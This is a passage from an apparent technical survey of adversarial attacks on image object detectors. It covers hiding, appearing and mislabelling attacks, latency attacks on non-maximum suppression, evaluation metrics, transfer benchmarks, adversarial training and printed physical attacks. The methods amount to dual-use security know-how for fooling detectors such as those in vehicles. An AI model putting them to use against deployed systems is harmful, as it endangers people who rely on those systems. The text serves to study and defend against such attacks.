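An attacker who doesn't need a particular error can raise the full loss for the true objects, and succeeds if the detector's list of objects is wrong in any way. The kind of error then varies from image to image. When Chow and colleagues ran such an attack on Faster R-CNN with four photographs, the detector reported false objects in three and nothing in the fourth, which showed two cats.

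### Five boxes on one pedestrian

Suppose five overlapping candidate boxes cover a pedestrian, all labelled "person", with confidence scores of 0.92, 0.88, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.30. The confidence threshold is 0.5. On the unaltered image, non-maximum suppression keeps only the 0.92 box.

Lowering the confidence of that box alone does not hide the pedestrian. If it falls to 0.10, it no longer suppresses the others, and the 0.88 box replaces it in the output. The attacker has to bring four boxes below the 0.5 threshold, lowering their scores by more than 0.42, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.05. The fifth is already below it. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.25 instead, all five scores have to fall, the highest by more than 0.67.

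Over all candidates i that match the pedestrian, the condition is

maxᵢ sᵢ < τ

If an attack lowers only the highest box score, another box can become the highest, much as another pixel change can grow when an L∞ attack reduces only the largest one. The sum of the amounts by which the scores exceed the threshold, Σᵢ max(0, sᵢ − τ), includes all four boxes. In this example it starts at 1.06 and reaches zero when no score is above the threshold. Vassilev and colleagues consider detectors harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to evade classification in several boxes of different scales.

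In an appearing attack, the attacker needs to produce only one false box. Suppression will not remove it unless a stronger box overlaps it. If the strongest candidate on an empty stretch of road has a confidence of 0.08, the attacker has to raise it by 0.42 to reach a threshold of 0.5, but only by 0.17 to reach a threshold of 0.25. Lowering the threshold therefore makes appearing attacks easier and hiding attacks harder.

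The attack that must change more boxes isn't necessarily harder in practice. The four boxes on the pedestrian depend on nearly the same pixels, so a change that lowers one box's score will often lower the others. The candidate on the road may contain little that resembles an object, so its score may be hard to raise.

### Boxes in the wrong place

If a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by 33 pixels, its IoU with its original position is 0.504, and at 34 pixels it is 0.493. With θ at 0.5, the first box would count as a correct detection, but the second would count as two errors, a missed object and a false detection. The second would also meet the hiding condition, even though the detector still places a person in roughly the right location.

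*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) gives an example close to this limit. In one photograph, the detector Mask R-CNN found a person with an IoU of 95%. Of the seven adversarial patches tried on the photograph, two stopped the detector from finding any person. With the other five, it still found one, but the best IoU was between 44% and 50%. All seven patches therefore hid the person at a θ of 0.5, but only two did at 0.4.

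An IoU threshold of 0.5 can also be far too lenient. *Overload* (2023) points out that some applications need very precise positions, and tiny shifts can cause serious failures in them. If a robot arm needs an object's position to within 5 pixels, an attack that shifts a 100-pixel box by 10 pixels succeeds. The IoU is still 0.82, so the 0.5 threshold would count the detection as correct.

An attacker can use non-maximum suppression to move a box. Winter and colleagues describe an attack called ShiftAttack, which raises the confidence of badly placed candidates until they displace better ones. Suppose all boxes are 100 pixels wide, the best candidate on an object is 20 pixels too far to the right, and a worse one is 40 pixels too far. The best candidate has an IoU of 0.67 with the object, the worse one has an IoU of 0.43, and the two candidates have an IoU of 0.67 with each other. If the suppression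 threshold is 0.5 and the attacker raises the worse candidate's confidence above the better one's, without lowering any score, the detector discards the better box and keeps one that does not match the object.

### A hidden stop sign and a mislabelled one

In one example from Chow and colleagues, a detector labels a stop sign "umbrella" but still correctly detects a car in the same picture. A hiding attack would have removed the sign's box. In both cases the detector fails to report a stop sign, but with the wrong label, the program that uses the detector's output still receives a box for the sign.

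A mislabelled object still appears in the detector's output, along with its position. A program that avoids every detected object, whatever its class, will still steer round a pedestrian labelled "dog", but not round one that the attack has hidden. Position matters less for a stop sign, because the purpose of detecting it is to learn what it means. If the sign is labelled "umbrella" and the program ignores umbrellas, the effect is the same as hiding the sign. If it is labelled "speed limit", the program may do something worse than ignore it, because it has received a false instruction.

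A mislabelled object and a missing one also leave different evidence for a defender. Some defences check whether the reported objects normally occur together, and these might flag an umbrella on a pole at a junction. Nguyen and colleagues list two attacks that get past such checks by using wrong labels that fit the scene. A missing sign leaves no label to check, though a defender could still detect the omission by comparing the reported objects with earlier video frames or a map.

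### The same goals under other names

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues divides attacks into those on integrity, meaning the accuracy of the output, and those on availability, meaning uninterrupted access to the model. The integrity attacks are "object vanishing" (hiding), "object fabrication" (appearing), "miscategorization" (mislabelling) and "random output", where any error counts as success. The only availability attack listed is "inference latency", which slows the detector down.

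Most other papers have equivalents of hiding and appearing. *DetectorGuard* (2021), for example, calls hiding a false-negative attack. Papers are less consistent in how they classify shifted boxes. *Overload* makes "mis-locating" one of four goals, beside appearing, hiding and misclassifying, whereas the survey mentions shrunken boxes under vanishing, and Winter and colleagues put ShiftAttack under "other outputs". The survey also counts redundant boxes as fabrication, so a second box on a real car would qualify there but would not meet the condition in the table above.

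Papers also use the word "targeted" inconsistently. The survey and *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) both treat hiding as a targeted attack, because the attacker wants a specific result, no detection. The latter paper's mislabelling attack is untargeted and lowers the confidence of the existing class. Chow and colleagues count mislabelling as a success only if the chosen label appears. DAG, an early method, assigns each candidate region a random wrong label and pushes the detector towards it. The survey classifies DAG as targeted miscategorization, while Chow and colleagues call it an "untargeted random attack". Both descriptions are defensible, because the method pushes towards specific labels but the attacker doesn't care which ones.

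### What a fall in average precision can hide

Most papers report how far an attack lowers mean average precision (mAP), but this drop does not show which kind of error the attack caused, so Winter and colleagues add two measures. APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label does not lower it. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects for which the most confident matching box has the right class.

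Suppose a detector perfectly finds the single pedestrian in each of 100 images, and all three measures start at 1. The table shows their approximate values after each of five attacks. "Mixed" means that false and correct boxes alternate when ranked by confidence.

| Effect of the attack | AP for "person" | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pedestrians hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 pedestrians labelled "dog" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
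| 50 boxes shifted to an IoU of 0.45, mixed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 false "person" boxes added, mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 false "person" boxes added, all ranked below the correct ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three very different attacks each give an average precision of 0.5. In the last row, the detector reports a nonexistent pedestrian in every image, but no measure changes. The false boxes rank below the correct detections of every real pedestrian, so they don't affect the area under the curve.

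Average precision can miss a hiding attack because it depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, not on the operator's threshold. If an attack lowers the confidence of every correct box from about 0.9 to about 0.4 without changing the ranking, a system with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports those objects. Average precision still stays the same if the evaluation keeps low-confidence boxes, as evaluations normally do.

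The published results fit this pattern. Nguyen and colleagues ran attacks from the family that Chow and colleagues developed against YOLOv3, with a budget of 10/255 and ten steps. The mAP fell from 52.8 to 21.7 when the aim was to cause any error, to 32.1 when it was to hide objects and to 38.3 when it was to make false objects appear. The appearing attack reduced mAP the least, but the size of that fall is a poor guide to how many false objects it created. Nguyen and colleagues warn in their survey that attacks with other aims may show only a small fall in mAP. For Faster R-CNN, they report a fall of 14.8% for the appearing attack, although their mAP figures, 58.1 before and 45.0 after, imply 22.5%.

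In tests by Winter and colleagues, a mislabelling attack called EBAD lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 by 74.5%, its CSR by 51.0% and its APloc by only 19.5%. Most objects were still located, but many had the wrong label. mAP fell more than CSR, probably because a mislabelled box counts twice, as a miss for the true class and as a false detection for the wrong one. PhantomSponges, an attack meant to add false objects and keep the real ones, lowered mAP by 16.0%, APloc by 10.1% and CSR by 11.4%. The fall in CSR means that the attack did not fully preserve the real detections.

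CSR depends on localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues present it as independent of them. Their formula divides by all real objects, including those that no box matches, so hiding half the pedestrians lowers CSR exactly as much as mislabelling half of them. A reader can tell the two cases apart only by comparing CSR with APloc. Dividing by the objects that some box still matches would measure labelling alone.

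### Success rates and what they divide by

A success rate can measure the attacker's goal directly, but the result depends on how the rate is defined. Chow and colleagues define the rate for hiding as the share of boxes reported on the unaltered image that match no box on the altered image. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) uses a "disappearance rate", the share of all real objects that match no box with a confidence above 0.5. This rate includes objects that the detector missed before the attack.

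The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes further measures. For one attack, success means removing every box from an image. The "instance-level blind degree" is the average number of objects still detected per image. The "image-level blind degree" is the share of images with at least one detection left, so, confusingly, a higher value means the detector is less blind.

Suppose 20 images show five pedestrians each, and the detector finds four in every image. An attack then hides 40 of the 80 detected pedestrians, either two in every image or all four in half of the images.

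| Measure | Before | Two hidden in each image | Four hidden in ten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected pedestrians that the attack hid | | 50% | 50% |
| All pedestrians not detected | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Images with no detection left | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average detections per image | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The same 40 hidden pedestrians give a success rate of 0%, 50% or 60%, depending on how success is counted. As with classifiers, a measure of the attack should leave out the 20 pedestrians the detector already missed without the attack, but someone deciding whether the detector is safe to use needs to know about all 60 misses.

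For appearing attacks, Chow and colleagues measure the share of images in which the detector reports more boxes than before. This counts an attack that adds a second box to a real car, but not one that removes the boxes from all three real objects in an image and adds three false ones. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* instead measures the share of reported boxes that match no real object, which would be 100% in the second case. It calls this figure "hallucinations per image", although it is a percentage of boxes.

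The survey's false positive rate is harder to use because it divides false detections by the sum of false detections and true negatives, meaning objects that are neither present nor reported. Nobody can count the objects absent from a picture, so the rate has no definite value until someone specifies which places to check. Winter and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the total number of predictions instead.

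Mislabelling has the same difficulties. Chow and colleagues require only that a box with the chosen label match the original box. If the detector removes overlapping boxes only within each class, a stop sign can keep its correct box and gain a second one labelled "umbrella", which their rule would count as a success. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) also requires the original object to disappear from the detections. It measures how much the boxes overlap too, because an absurdly small box could alert an anomaly detection system.

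All these rates depend on the thresholds used. If an attack leaves the five boxes on the pedestrian with confidences of 0.45, 0.40, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.10, it succeeds at a confidence threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.25. Overlap thresholds also vary. EBAD counts a mislabelled box as a success if its IoU is above 0.3, while *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* requires an IoU of 0.5 for a correct detection and sets a different confidence threshold for each detector. Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their experiments because the definitions varied too much to compare.

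### Small objects

The mix of object sizes in a test set also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues used two detectors to make altered images, then tested the images on other detectors as well. On one of these others, a version of Faster R-CNN, mAP fell by 27.2% for objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, by 16.9% for those up to 96 × 96 and by 13.5% for larger ones. They conclude that small objects are more vulnerable, and most of the detectors they tested follow this pattern. But YOLOv3 with its usual backbone, one of the two detectors used to make the images, lost slightly more mAP on large objects (22.4%) than on small ones (20.8%).

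Part of the gap may come from how it is measured. Detectors usually score lower on small objects even without an attack, so losing the same number of points is a larger percentage drop. A fall from 20 to 15 is a 25% drop, while a fall from 50 to 45 is 10%. Small boxes also fail the overlap test more easily. A sideways error of 5 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.60 for a box 20 pixels wide, but only to 0.90 for one 100 pixels wide. The survey's figures for each size average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the smaller box would fail most of those thresholds.

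### Attacks on running time

An attacker may flood a detector with false boxes either for the false detections themselves or to slow the detector so much that its output comes too late. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs. If none overlap enough for it to discard any, 100 boxes take 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 take about 50 million.

An attack on running time therefore succeeds when it makes the detector miss a deadline. Nguyen and colleagues cite a requirement of at least 10 frames per second for fast objects such as traffic. At that rate, an attack succeeds if it makes a frame take more than 100 milliseconds to process, whatever the final list of detections contains. The attacker tries to increase the number of candidate boxes that reach the suppression step, which can be much larger than the number of boxes in the output.

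In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as an integrity violation, in which the attacker forces a system to produce wrong predictions. They class "energy-latency attacks", which increase computing time and energy use, as availability breakdowns, in which other users lose timely and reliable access. Nguyen and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey. Winter and colleagues treat slower processing mainly as a side effect, because PhantomSponges causes it by adding false objects.

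An altered image can be both an evasion attack and an availability attack on a detector if it adds thousands of false boxes to the output and delays the result. If the extra candidates slow the suppression step but the detector discards them before it reports anything, the final list of boxes is correct but late. Measures based on the boxes would not register that attack, so an evaluator also has to time the detector.

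## How attacks on detectors work and how detectors compare

Digital attacks on detectors, like those on classifiers, use the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels and usually limit how much the pixels can change. The loss is harder to design for a detector because it has to account for hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes and sometimes for the step that discards overlapping ones.

### Many proposals at once

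Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated a detector as a classifier that labels many regions of one picture. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), needs the detector's weights, the image, a set of proposals with their correct labels, and a wrong label for each proposal. To choose the wrong labels, DAG shuffles the classes at random once per image, so that it may push every "person" proposal towards "sofa" and every "dog" proposal towards "train". It then minimises

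L = Σₙ [Z(x′, n, lₙ) − Z(x′, n, l′ₙ)]

Here Z(x′, n, l) is the logit of class l for proposal n, lₙ is the correct label and l′ₙ is the wrong one. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the proposals that the detector still labels correctly.
2. Add up the gradients for those proposals only.
3. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is half a step on the 0–255 scale, and change the image by that amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

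DAG stops when no proposal keeps its correct label, or after 150 rounds. Dropping proposals that already have a wrong label saves computation. It also keeps the attack from pushing them further than necessary, much as the floor in Carlini and Wagner's objective does.

But the altered image can produce new proposals, which the detector may label correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked a much denser set of proposals. They raised the overlap threshold for suppressing proposals from 0.7 to 0.9, which increased the average number per image from about 300 to about 3,000. From these, they kept the proposals that overlapped a real object and for which the detector gave that object's class some confidence. Most boxes the detector might propose later then lie within a few pixels of one already attacked.

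On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, DAG reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 69.1% to 5.9% with a VGG-16 backbone (the network that extracts the features), and from 58.7% to 3.6% with the smaller ZFNet. It took an average of 41 and 47 rounds, respectively. DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, but the typical change to a pixel was less than one step on the 0–255 scale. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, mAP stayed within half a point of its value without an attack, so the damage comes from the perturbations' spatial pattern rather than their size.

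### One family of losses for several goals

TOG, the family of attacks by Chow and colleagues, uses the detector's own training losses instead of random labels. The objectness loss is usually a cross-entropy over all candidates. If the attacker computes it as though the image contained no objects, it becomes

L = −Σᵢ log(1 − oᵢ)

where oᵢ is the objectness score of candidate i. The hiding attack lowers this loss, the appearing attack raises it, and the mislabelling attack uses the full training loss with chosen classes. All three update the image as PGD does.

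If the five boxes on the pedestrian in the earlier example had objectness scores of 0.92, 0.88, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.30, the loss would start at about 7.0. Its gradient with respect to the raw score behind each oᵢ equals oᵢ, so the attack pushes hardest on the most confident boxes. This suits a hiding attack, which has to lower the scores of those boxes. It works less well for an appearing attack, because a candidate box on an empty road with a score of 0.08 gets less than a tenth of the push on the 0.92 box.

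Winter and colleagues tested TOG images on the YOLOv3 implementation supplied with TOG and on the one in MMDetection, a widely used software library. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Goal | TOG's YOLOv3 | MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Any error | 1.9 | 59.5 |
| Hiding | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Appearing | 37.1 | 68.2 |
| Mislabelling as the second most likely class | 20.5 | 70.2 |
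| Mislabelling as the least likely class | 16.4 | 69.7 |

TOG removes almost all the accuracy of the detector whose weights it uses, but most of this effect disappears on a second network of the same design. An attacker who knows only that the target is a YOLOv3 therefore can't rely on TOG.

### Getting past non-maximum suppression

Daedalus, published by Wang and colleagues in 2021, defeats suppression by shrinking the boxes. Suppose two candidates measure 100 × 100 pixels and their centres lie 20 pixels apart. Their IoU is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove the weaker one. If the attack shrinks both to 20 × 20 without moving their centres, the boxes only touch, so their IoU is zero and both survive. A simple loss with this effect adds two terms for every candidate, (1 − sᵢ)² for its confidence sᵢ and the square of the box's share of the image area. Lowering this loss by gradient descent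 makes the candidates confident and small. The detector then returns many densely packed false detections, so Wang and colleagues measure success mainly by the false positive rate.

PhantomSponges (Shapira and colleagues, 2023) uses extra boxes to slow the detector down. The attacker computes a universal perturbation from a set of training images and optimizes it to send many candidate boxes to the suppression step, keep the overlap between boxes low and preserve the real detections. Winter and colleagues computed the perturbation on YOLOv3 with an L2 limit and the default loss weights, 1 for the number of candidates and 10 for the overlap.

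They measured accuracy but not running time, so their results don't show whether the pattern slowed the detector, which was its main purpose. The pattern lowered DETR's mAP by 18.4%, slightly more than it lowered YOLOv3's. DETR has no non-maximum suppression step to overload, so at least on DETR, the pattern must have caused errors in some other way.

### Seven detectors under the same attacks

In the first transfer tests on detectors, perturbations transferred poorly between backbones. Xie and colleagues made DAG perturbations for the ZFNet detector. These lowered mAP from 61.1% to 22.2% on a copy of that detector trained on more data, but only from 69.1% to 66.0% on the VGG-16 detector. Adding together perturbations made for two different backbones worked better. On R-FCN, another two-stage detector, they lowered mAP by 3.4 and 5.3 points separately and by 10.8 points combined.

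The February 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues tests whether newer attacks do better. It covers seven detectors trained on COCO, tests them on the PASCAL VOC 2007 images and counts a match at an IoU of 0.5. It includes only digital attacks that may change the whole image and have public code. PhantomSponges is one of the four that the researchers selected. The others are:

- CAA, a mislabelling attack that computes each perturbation against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together and takes account of which objects usually occur together.
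- EBAD, a mislabelling attack that combines several surrogates and adjusts the weight of each according to the loss it reads from a victim model.
- OSFD, which accepts any error and distorts the features inside a surrogate instead of its final scores.

No recent hiding attack had public code, so the benchmark contains none. The researchers also excluded TOG because it transfers so poorly.

The table shows how much each attack lowered mAP, as a percentage of the clean value. The name in brackets is the model used to compute the attack or, for EBAD, the victim model. DINO is a successor to DETR. Swin is a transformer backbone, and the other backbones are convolutional.

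| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
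| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Their results support this for DINO, but not for such detectors in general. DETR also uses a transformer, and OSFD cut its mAP by about 90% whichever surrogate produced the attack. YOLOX, a convolutional detector, resisted CAA and EBAD nearly as well as DINO did.

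The backbone seems to matter at least as much as the type of detector. OSFD did the most damage to DINO when the attack was built on Mask R-CNN, the only surrogate with a Swin backbone. The paper's table lists DINO's loss in that case as 40.2%, although its text gives 27.3% as the maximum under OSFD.

The attacks also differ in running time and visibility. CAA took 84 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and EBAD 17. OSFD had the smallest L∞ change in the benchmark, 7 steps on the 0–255 scale. But it scored 0.19 on LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them, while EBAD with a limit of 10 steps scored 0.11. Winter and colleagues judged by eye that changes were hard to see below an LPIPS score of 0.2 and visible above 0.3. They argue that LPIPS is a much better guide than L∞ to what people notice.

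### Direct attacks on transformer detectors

The benchmark contains no attack computed on DINO's own weights. The result of a transfer test depends on both how sensitive the target is and how closely its gradients resemble the surrogate's. In the earlier linear classifier example, a change aligned with the weights did far more damage than random noise of the same size. If a surrogate's gradients were unrelated to the target's, even a very fragile target would therefore look robust.

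In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) attacked detection transformers with a method called AFOG. It follows the gradient of a detection loss and also learns how much to weight each pixel, so that the perturbation concentrates on vulnerable regions. The basic version is designed to cause any kind of error, and other versions make the detector miss objects or report ones that aren't there. They tested AFOG on twelve detection transformers and claim an improvement of up to 83% over earlier attacks.

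With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, AFOG reduced the mAP of DINO with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8% to 7.3% on COCO, where mAP is averaged over stricter IoU thresholds than in the February benchmark. This result comes from AFOG's own paper, as cited in *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026). The same comparison lists five attacks made on other detectors, which left DINO's mAP between 42.3% and 50.7% with twice the budget. DINO would have seemed fairly robust if tested only against those five.

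AFOG resizes images before attacking them, and the attack loses much of its effect when they are resized back. Winter and colleagues found that DETR's mAP was 13.2% on the attacked images at AFOG's size but 66.6% after they restored the original dimensions. They therefore excluded AFOG from the benchmark. The finding limits the attack's practical use but doesn't show that DETR is robust, because an attacker could include the resizing in the gradient computation.

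Jayasundara and colleagues attacked attention, the transformer mechanism that determines how much each position in the image draws on the others. For every position inside a detected box, the encoder computes a logit for each position it might draw on. The attacker records these logits on the clean image and turns them into a corrupted target, for example by making them all equal or reversing their order. PGD then minimises the mean squared difference between the actual logits and the target. The attack uses no detection loss, yet with the same budget and number of steps as AFOG, it reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1% to 0.97% and DINO's to 1.44%. Random noise of the same size left them at 39.9% and 56.2%.

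Those two results use the best of four corrupted targets for each detector. With equal logits as the target for every detector, the advantage over AFOG was small on the largest model tested, a version of DINO with over a billion parameters (11.6% against 12.2%), and disappeared on another version with a ConvNeXt backbone. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention. But the perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the attention layers, so the results do not rule out a fragile backbone that feeds them corrupted features. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, Alam and colleagues (2025) instead used a pair of patches to redirect the attention of such detectors, which reduced average precision on COCO to zero.

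Perturbations also transfer well from one detection transformer to another. The attention attack computed on DETR lowered the mAP of a DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone from 49.2% to 12.2%, and the same attack computed on DINO lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1% to 12.4%. The two models used the same type of backbone, which may have helped the perturbations transfer. DINO's resistance in the February benchmark therefore probably depends heavily on which surrogates were used.

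### Which pixels and which pictures

An attacker without the detector's weights can still find out which pixels a detection depends on. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a method, BlackCAtt, that masks parts of an image until it finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the detection when all other pixels are set to a neutral value. It then alters only pixels in that set to remove a detection, change its label or add a new one. BlackCAtt needs only the labels and boxes the detector returns.

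In 62% of the COCO cases examined, the minimal set extended beyond the object's bounding box. Blurring, shifting or adding noise once to the part of the set inside the box removed 7.8% of a YOLO model's detections. Changes to the part outside removed 3.3%, but the successful ones altered about a third as many pixels. For RT-DETR, a transformer detector, the rates were only 0.10% and 0.07%. These one-step changes involve no search, so the low rates for RT-DETR don't show that it would resist a stronger attack.

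Navaratnarajah and colleagues also combined BlackCAtt with the Square Attack, which requires the detector's confidence scores. Restricting the attack to the minimal set reduced the altered share of the image from 98.7% to 7.2%, with a similar success rate. Some detections are already easy to remove. In one illustration, a slight blur outside the box removed a "cake" detection whose original confidence was only 0.273.

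With the weights, an attacker can estimate in advance how hard it will be to hide a person, as Xu, Wang and Lu showed in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026). For a detected person with confidence s and a threshold τ, they define the margin g = log s − log τ. They measure its gradient b and its curvature κ in the direction in which it falls fastest, and take the smallest distance r that solves

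g − br + ½κr² = 0

With no curvature, r is g/b, the same linear estimate DeepFool uses for classifiers. If τ is 0.5 and b is 2, a person detected with a confidence of 0.92 has an r of 0.305, and one with a confidence of 0.55 has an r of 0.048. An image's score is the lowest r among the people in it, because the attack counts as successful once one person disappears.

Xu and colleagues compared this score with the number of steps that two attacks needed on YOLOv8s, using two datasets of street scenes. The rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.975 and 0.922 for PGD, and 0.607 and 0.701 for TOG. High correlations are less surprising for PGD because the number of steps is nearly the estimated distance divided by the step size. If each step covers a distance of 0.005, the first person in the example needs about 61 steps and the second about 10. The TOG correlations, though lower, are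 better evidence that some images are harder to attack whatever the method.

The score can also guide how many PGD steps to give each image. When Xu and colleagues gave harder images more steps, the success rate was 3.45 points higher on one dataset than with a uniform allocation of about the same total, but 0.41 points lower on the other. The study ranks images, not kinds of people, so it does not show whether clothing, height or distance from the camera makes someone easier to hide.

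### Training detectors on attacks

Adversarial training, the most studied defence, trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For a detector, the labels include boxes as well as classes. In its basic form, the training algorithm attacks each image, computes the combined class, location and objectness loss on the attacked image, and updates the weights to reduce that loss.

The parts of that loss can conflict. Suppose an attack can change each of two pixel values by up to 0.03, and the gradient of the class loss is (0.5, −0.4) while that of the location loss is (−0.3, 0.6). The strongest attack on the class loss raises the first value and lowers the second, which increases the class loss by 0.027 but reduces the location loss by the same amount. An attack on the sum of the two losses raises both values, which increases the class loss by only 0.003 and the location loss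 by 0.009. A detector trained only on the combined attack would never be trained against the strongest attack on either loss. According to Winter and colleagues, one of the first attempts at adversarial training for detectors, by Zhang and Wang in 2019, already treated the training as a problem with several tasks.

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on sets of attacked images prepared in advance. Computing new attacks throughout training would have been very slow, because OSFD takes 44 seconds per image, or about 61 hours for a single pass through 5,000 images. The table gives the mAP of YOLOv3 in per cent, with CAA limited to 30 steps and EBAD to 50.

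| Fine-tuned on | Clean images | CAA | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD works nearly as well as training on the best single attack in every column, and better than training on any single attack against CAA. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different aims, since OSFD disturbs both locations and classes while EBAD disturbs mainly classes. Mixing OSFD with CAA helped less. The strength of the training attack also mattered, and training on the weak PhantomSponges pattern left mAP under OSFD at 27.3%. Adding clean images to the training set reduced robustness much more than it improved clean accuracy.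 When only a quarter of the images carried CAA perturbations, clean mAP recovered by about two points, but mAP under OSFD dropped from 53.0% to 23.0%.

These figures probably overstate how robust the trained detectors are. The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.5% on clean images and 73.9% on images altered by a weaker version of CAA. An attack computed against that detector should not improve its accuracy, so the test images were most likely made for other weights, such as those of the original YOLOv3. If so, the table shows resistance to known attacks, and an adaptive attack that uses the trained detector's gradients could do much more damage.

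Another approach starts from a robust backbone. The backbone turns the pixels into features, and every later stage uses only those features, so a perturbation that hardly changes them can do little harm. In 2025 Li, Chen and Hu initialised detectors with backbones already trained on adversarial examples. Winter and colleagues report that this made the detectors significantly more robust without changing their architecture.

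## Attacks with printed patches and physical objects

The attacks described so far set pixel values directly. An attacker working on a real object can change only its surface or surroundings. A camera then turns the result into pixels, and the attacker may not control the camera's distance, its angle or the lighting.

### What a camera does to a pattern

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) write in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that the lens, the camera's image processor and changes in distance, angle and light make the pattern a model receives differ from the one the attacker designed.

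Distance removes fine detail. A sign that is 90 pixels wide in a picture taken from 5 metres is 30 pixels wide from 15 metres, so each pixel in the farther picture averages what was a 3 × 3 block in the closer one. If an attack alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixel values by 8 on the 0–255 scale, the average change over the block is less than 1, whereas raising all nine values by 8 preserves the full change. Blur from movement or poor focus also averages neighbouring values.

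A different viewing angle squeezes the pattern, so a change computed for one pixel lands on another. Light that is 20% brighter turns a pixel value of 120 into 144, a shift three times the common budget of 8, although it affects the whole picture in much the same way. Printers also add errors because they can't reproduce every colour a screen can show.

### Printed photographs

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether ordinary adversarial examples still work after being printed. The researchers used FGSM and two iterative attacks on Inception-v3 to change each pixel value by at most 16 steps, without accounting for the effects of a camera. They printed clean and altered photographs on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light. Software used codes in the corners of each page to straighten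 and crop the pictures.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the "destruction rate", the share of working adversarial examples that the model labels correctly after they are photographed. If 80 altered images fool the model as files and 20 of them get the right label once photographed, the rate is 25%. They report that a large fraction of the examples still fooled the classifier. FGSM's examples survived especially well, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). A likely reason is that iterative attacks make finer changes, which depend more on exact pixel values, so an attack that is stronger on files can be weaker on printed images.

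The test was mild because the phone pointed roughly straight at the page and the software undid much of the remaining distortion. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the set-up with six images and a newer phone, but this time printing destroyed the ordinary FGSM and PGD changes, and the classifier labelled the photographed images correctly. Six images are too few to overturn the earlier finding, but the comparison suggests that whether adversarial changes survive printing and photographing depends heavily on the equipment.

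The 2024 paper then computed the loss from the model's predictions on the printed and photographed image, and applied the gradient to the digital file as if printing and photography had not changed the image. With this correction, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, at perturbation budgets between 2/255 and 16/255. The same images were less effective as digital files because the attack had fitted them to the printer and camera.

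A moving camera is a harder test for a printed pattern than a phone held over a page. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a camera that takes ten frames a second photographs a road sign every 1.4 metres. A pattern that works at one distance may fail in the next frame. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argued on these grounds that adversarial examples are no concern for the detectors in autonomous vehicles, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

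### Optimising over many views at once

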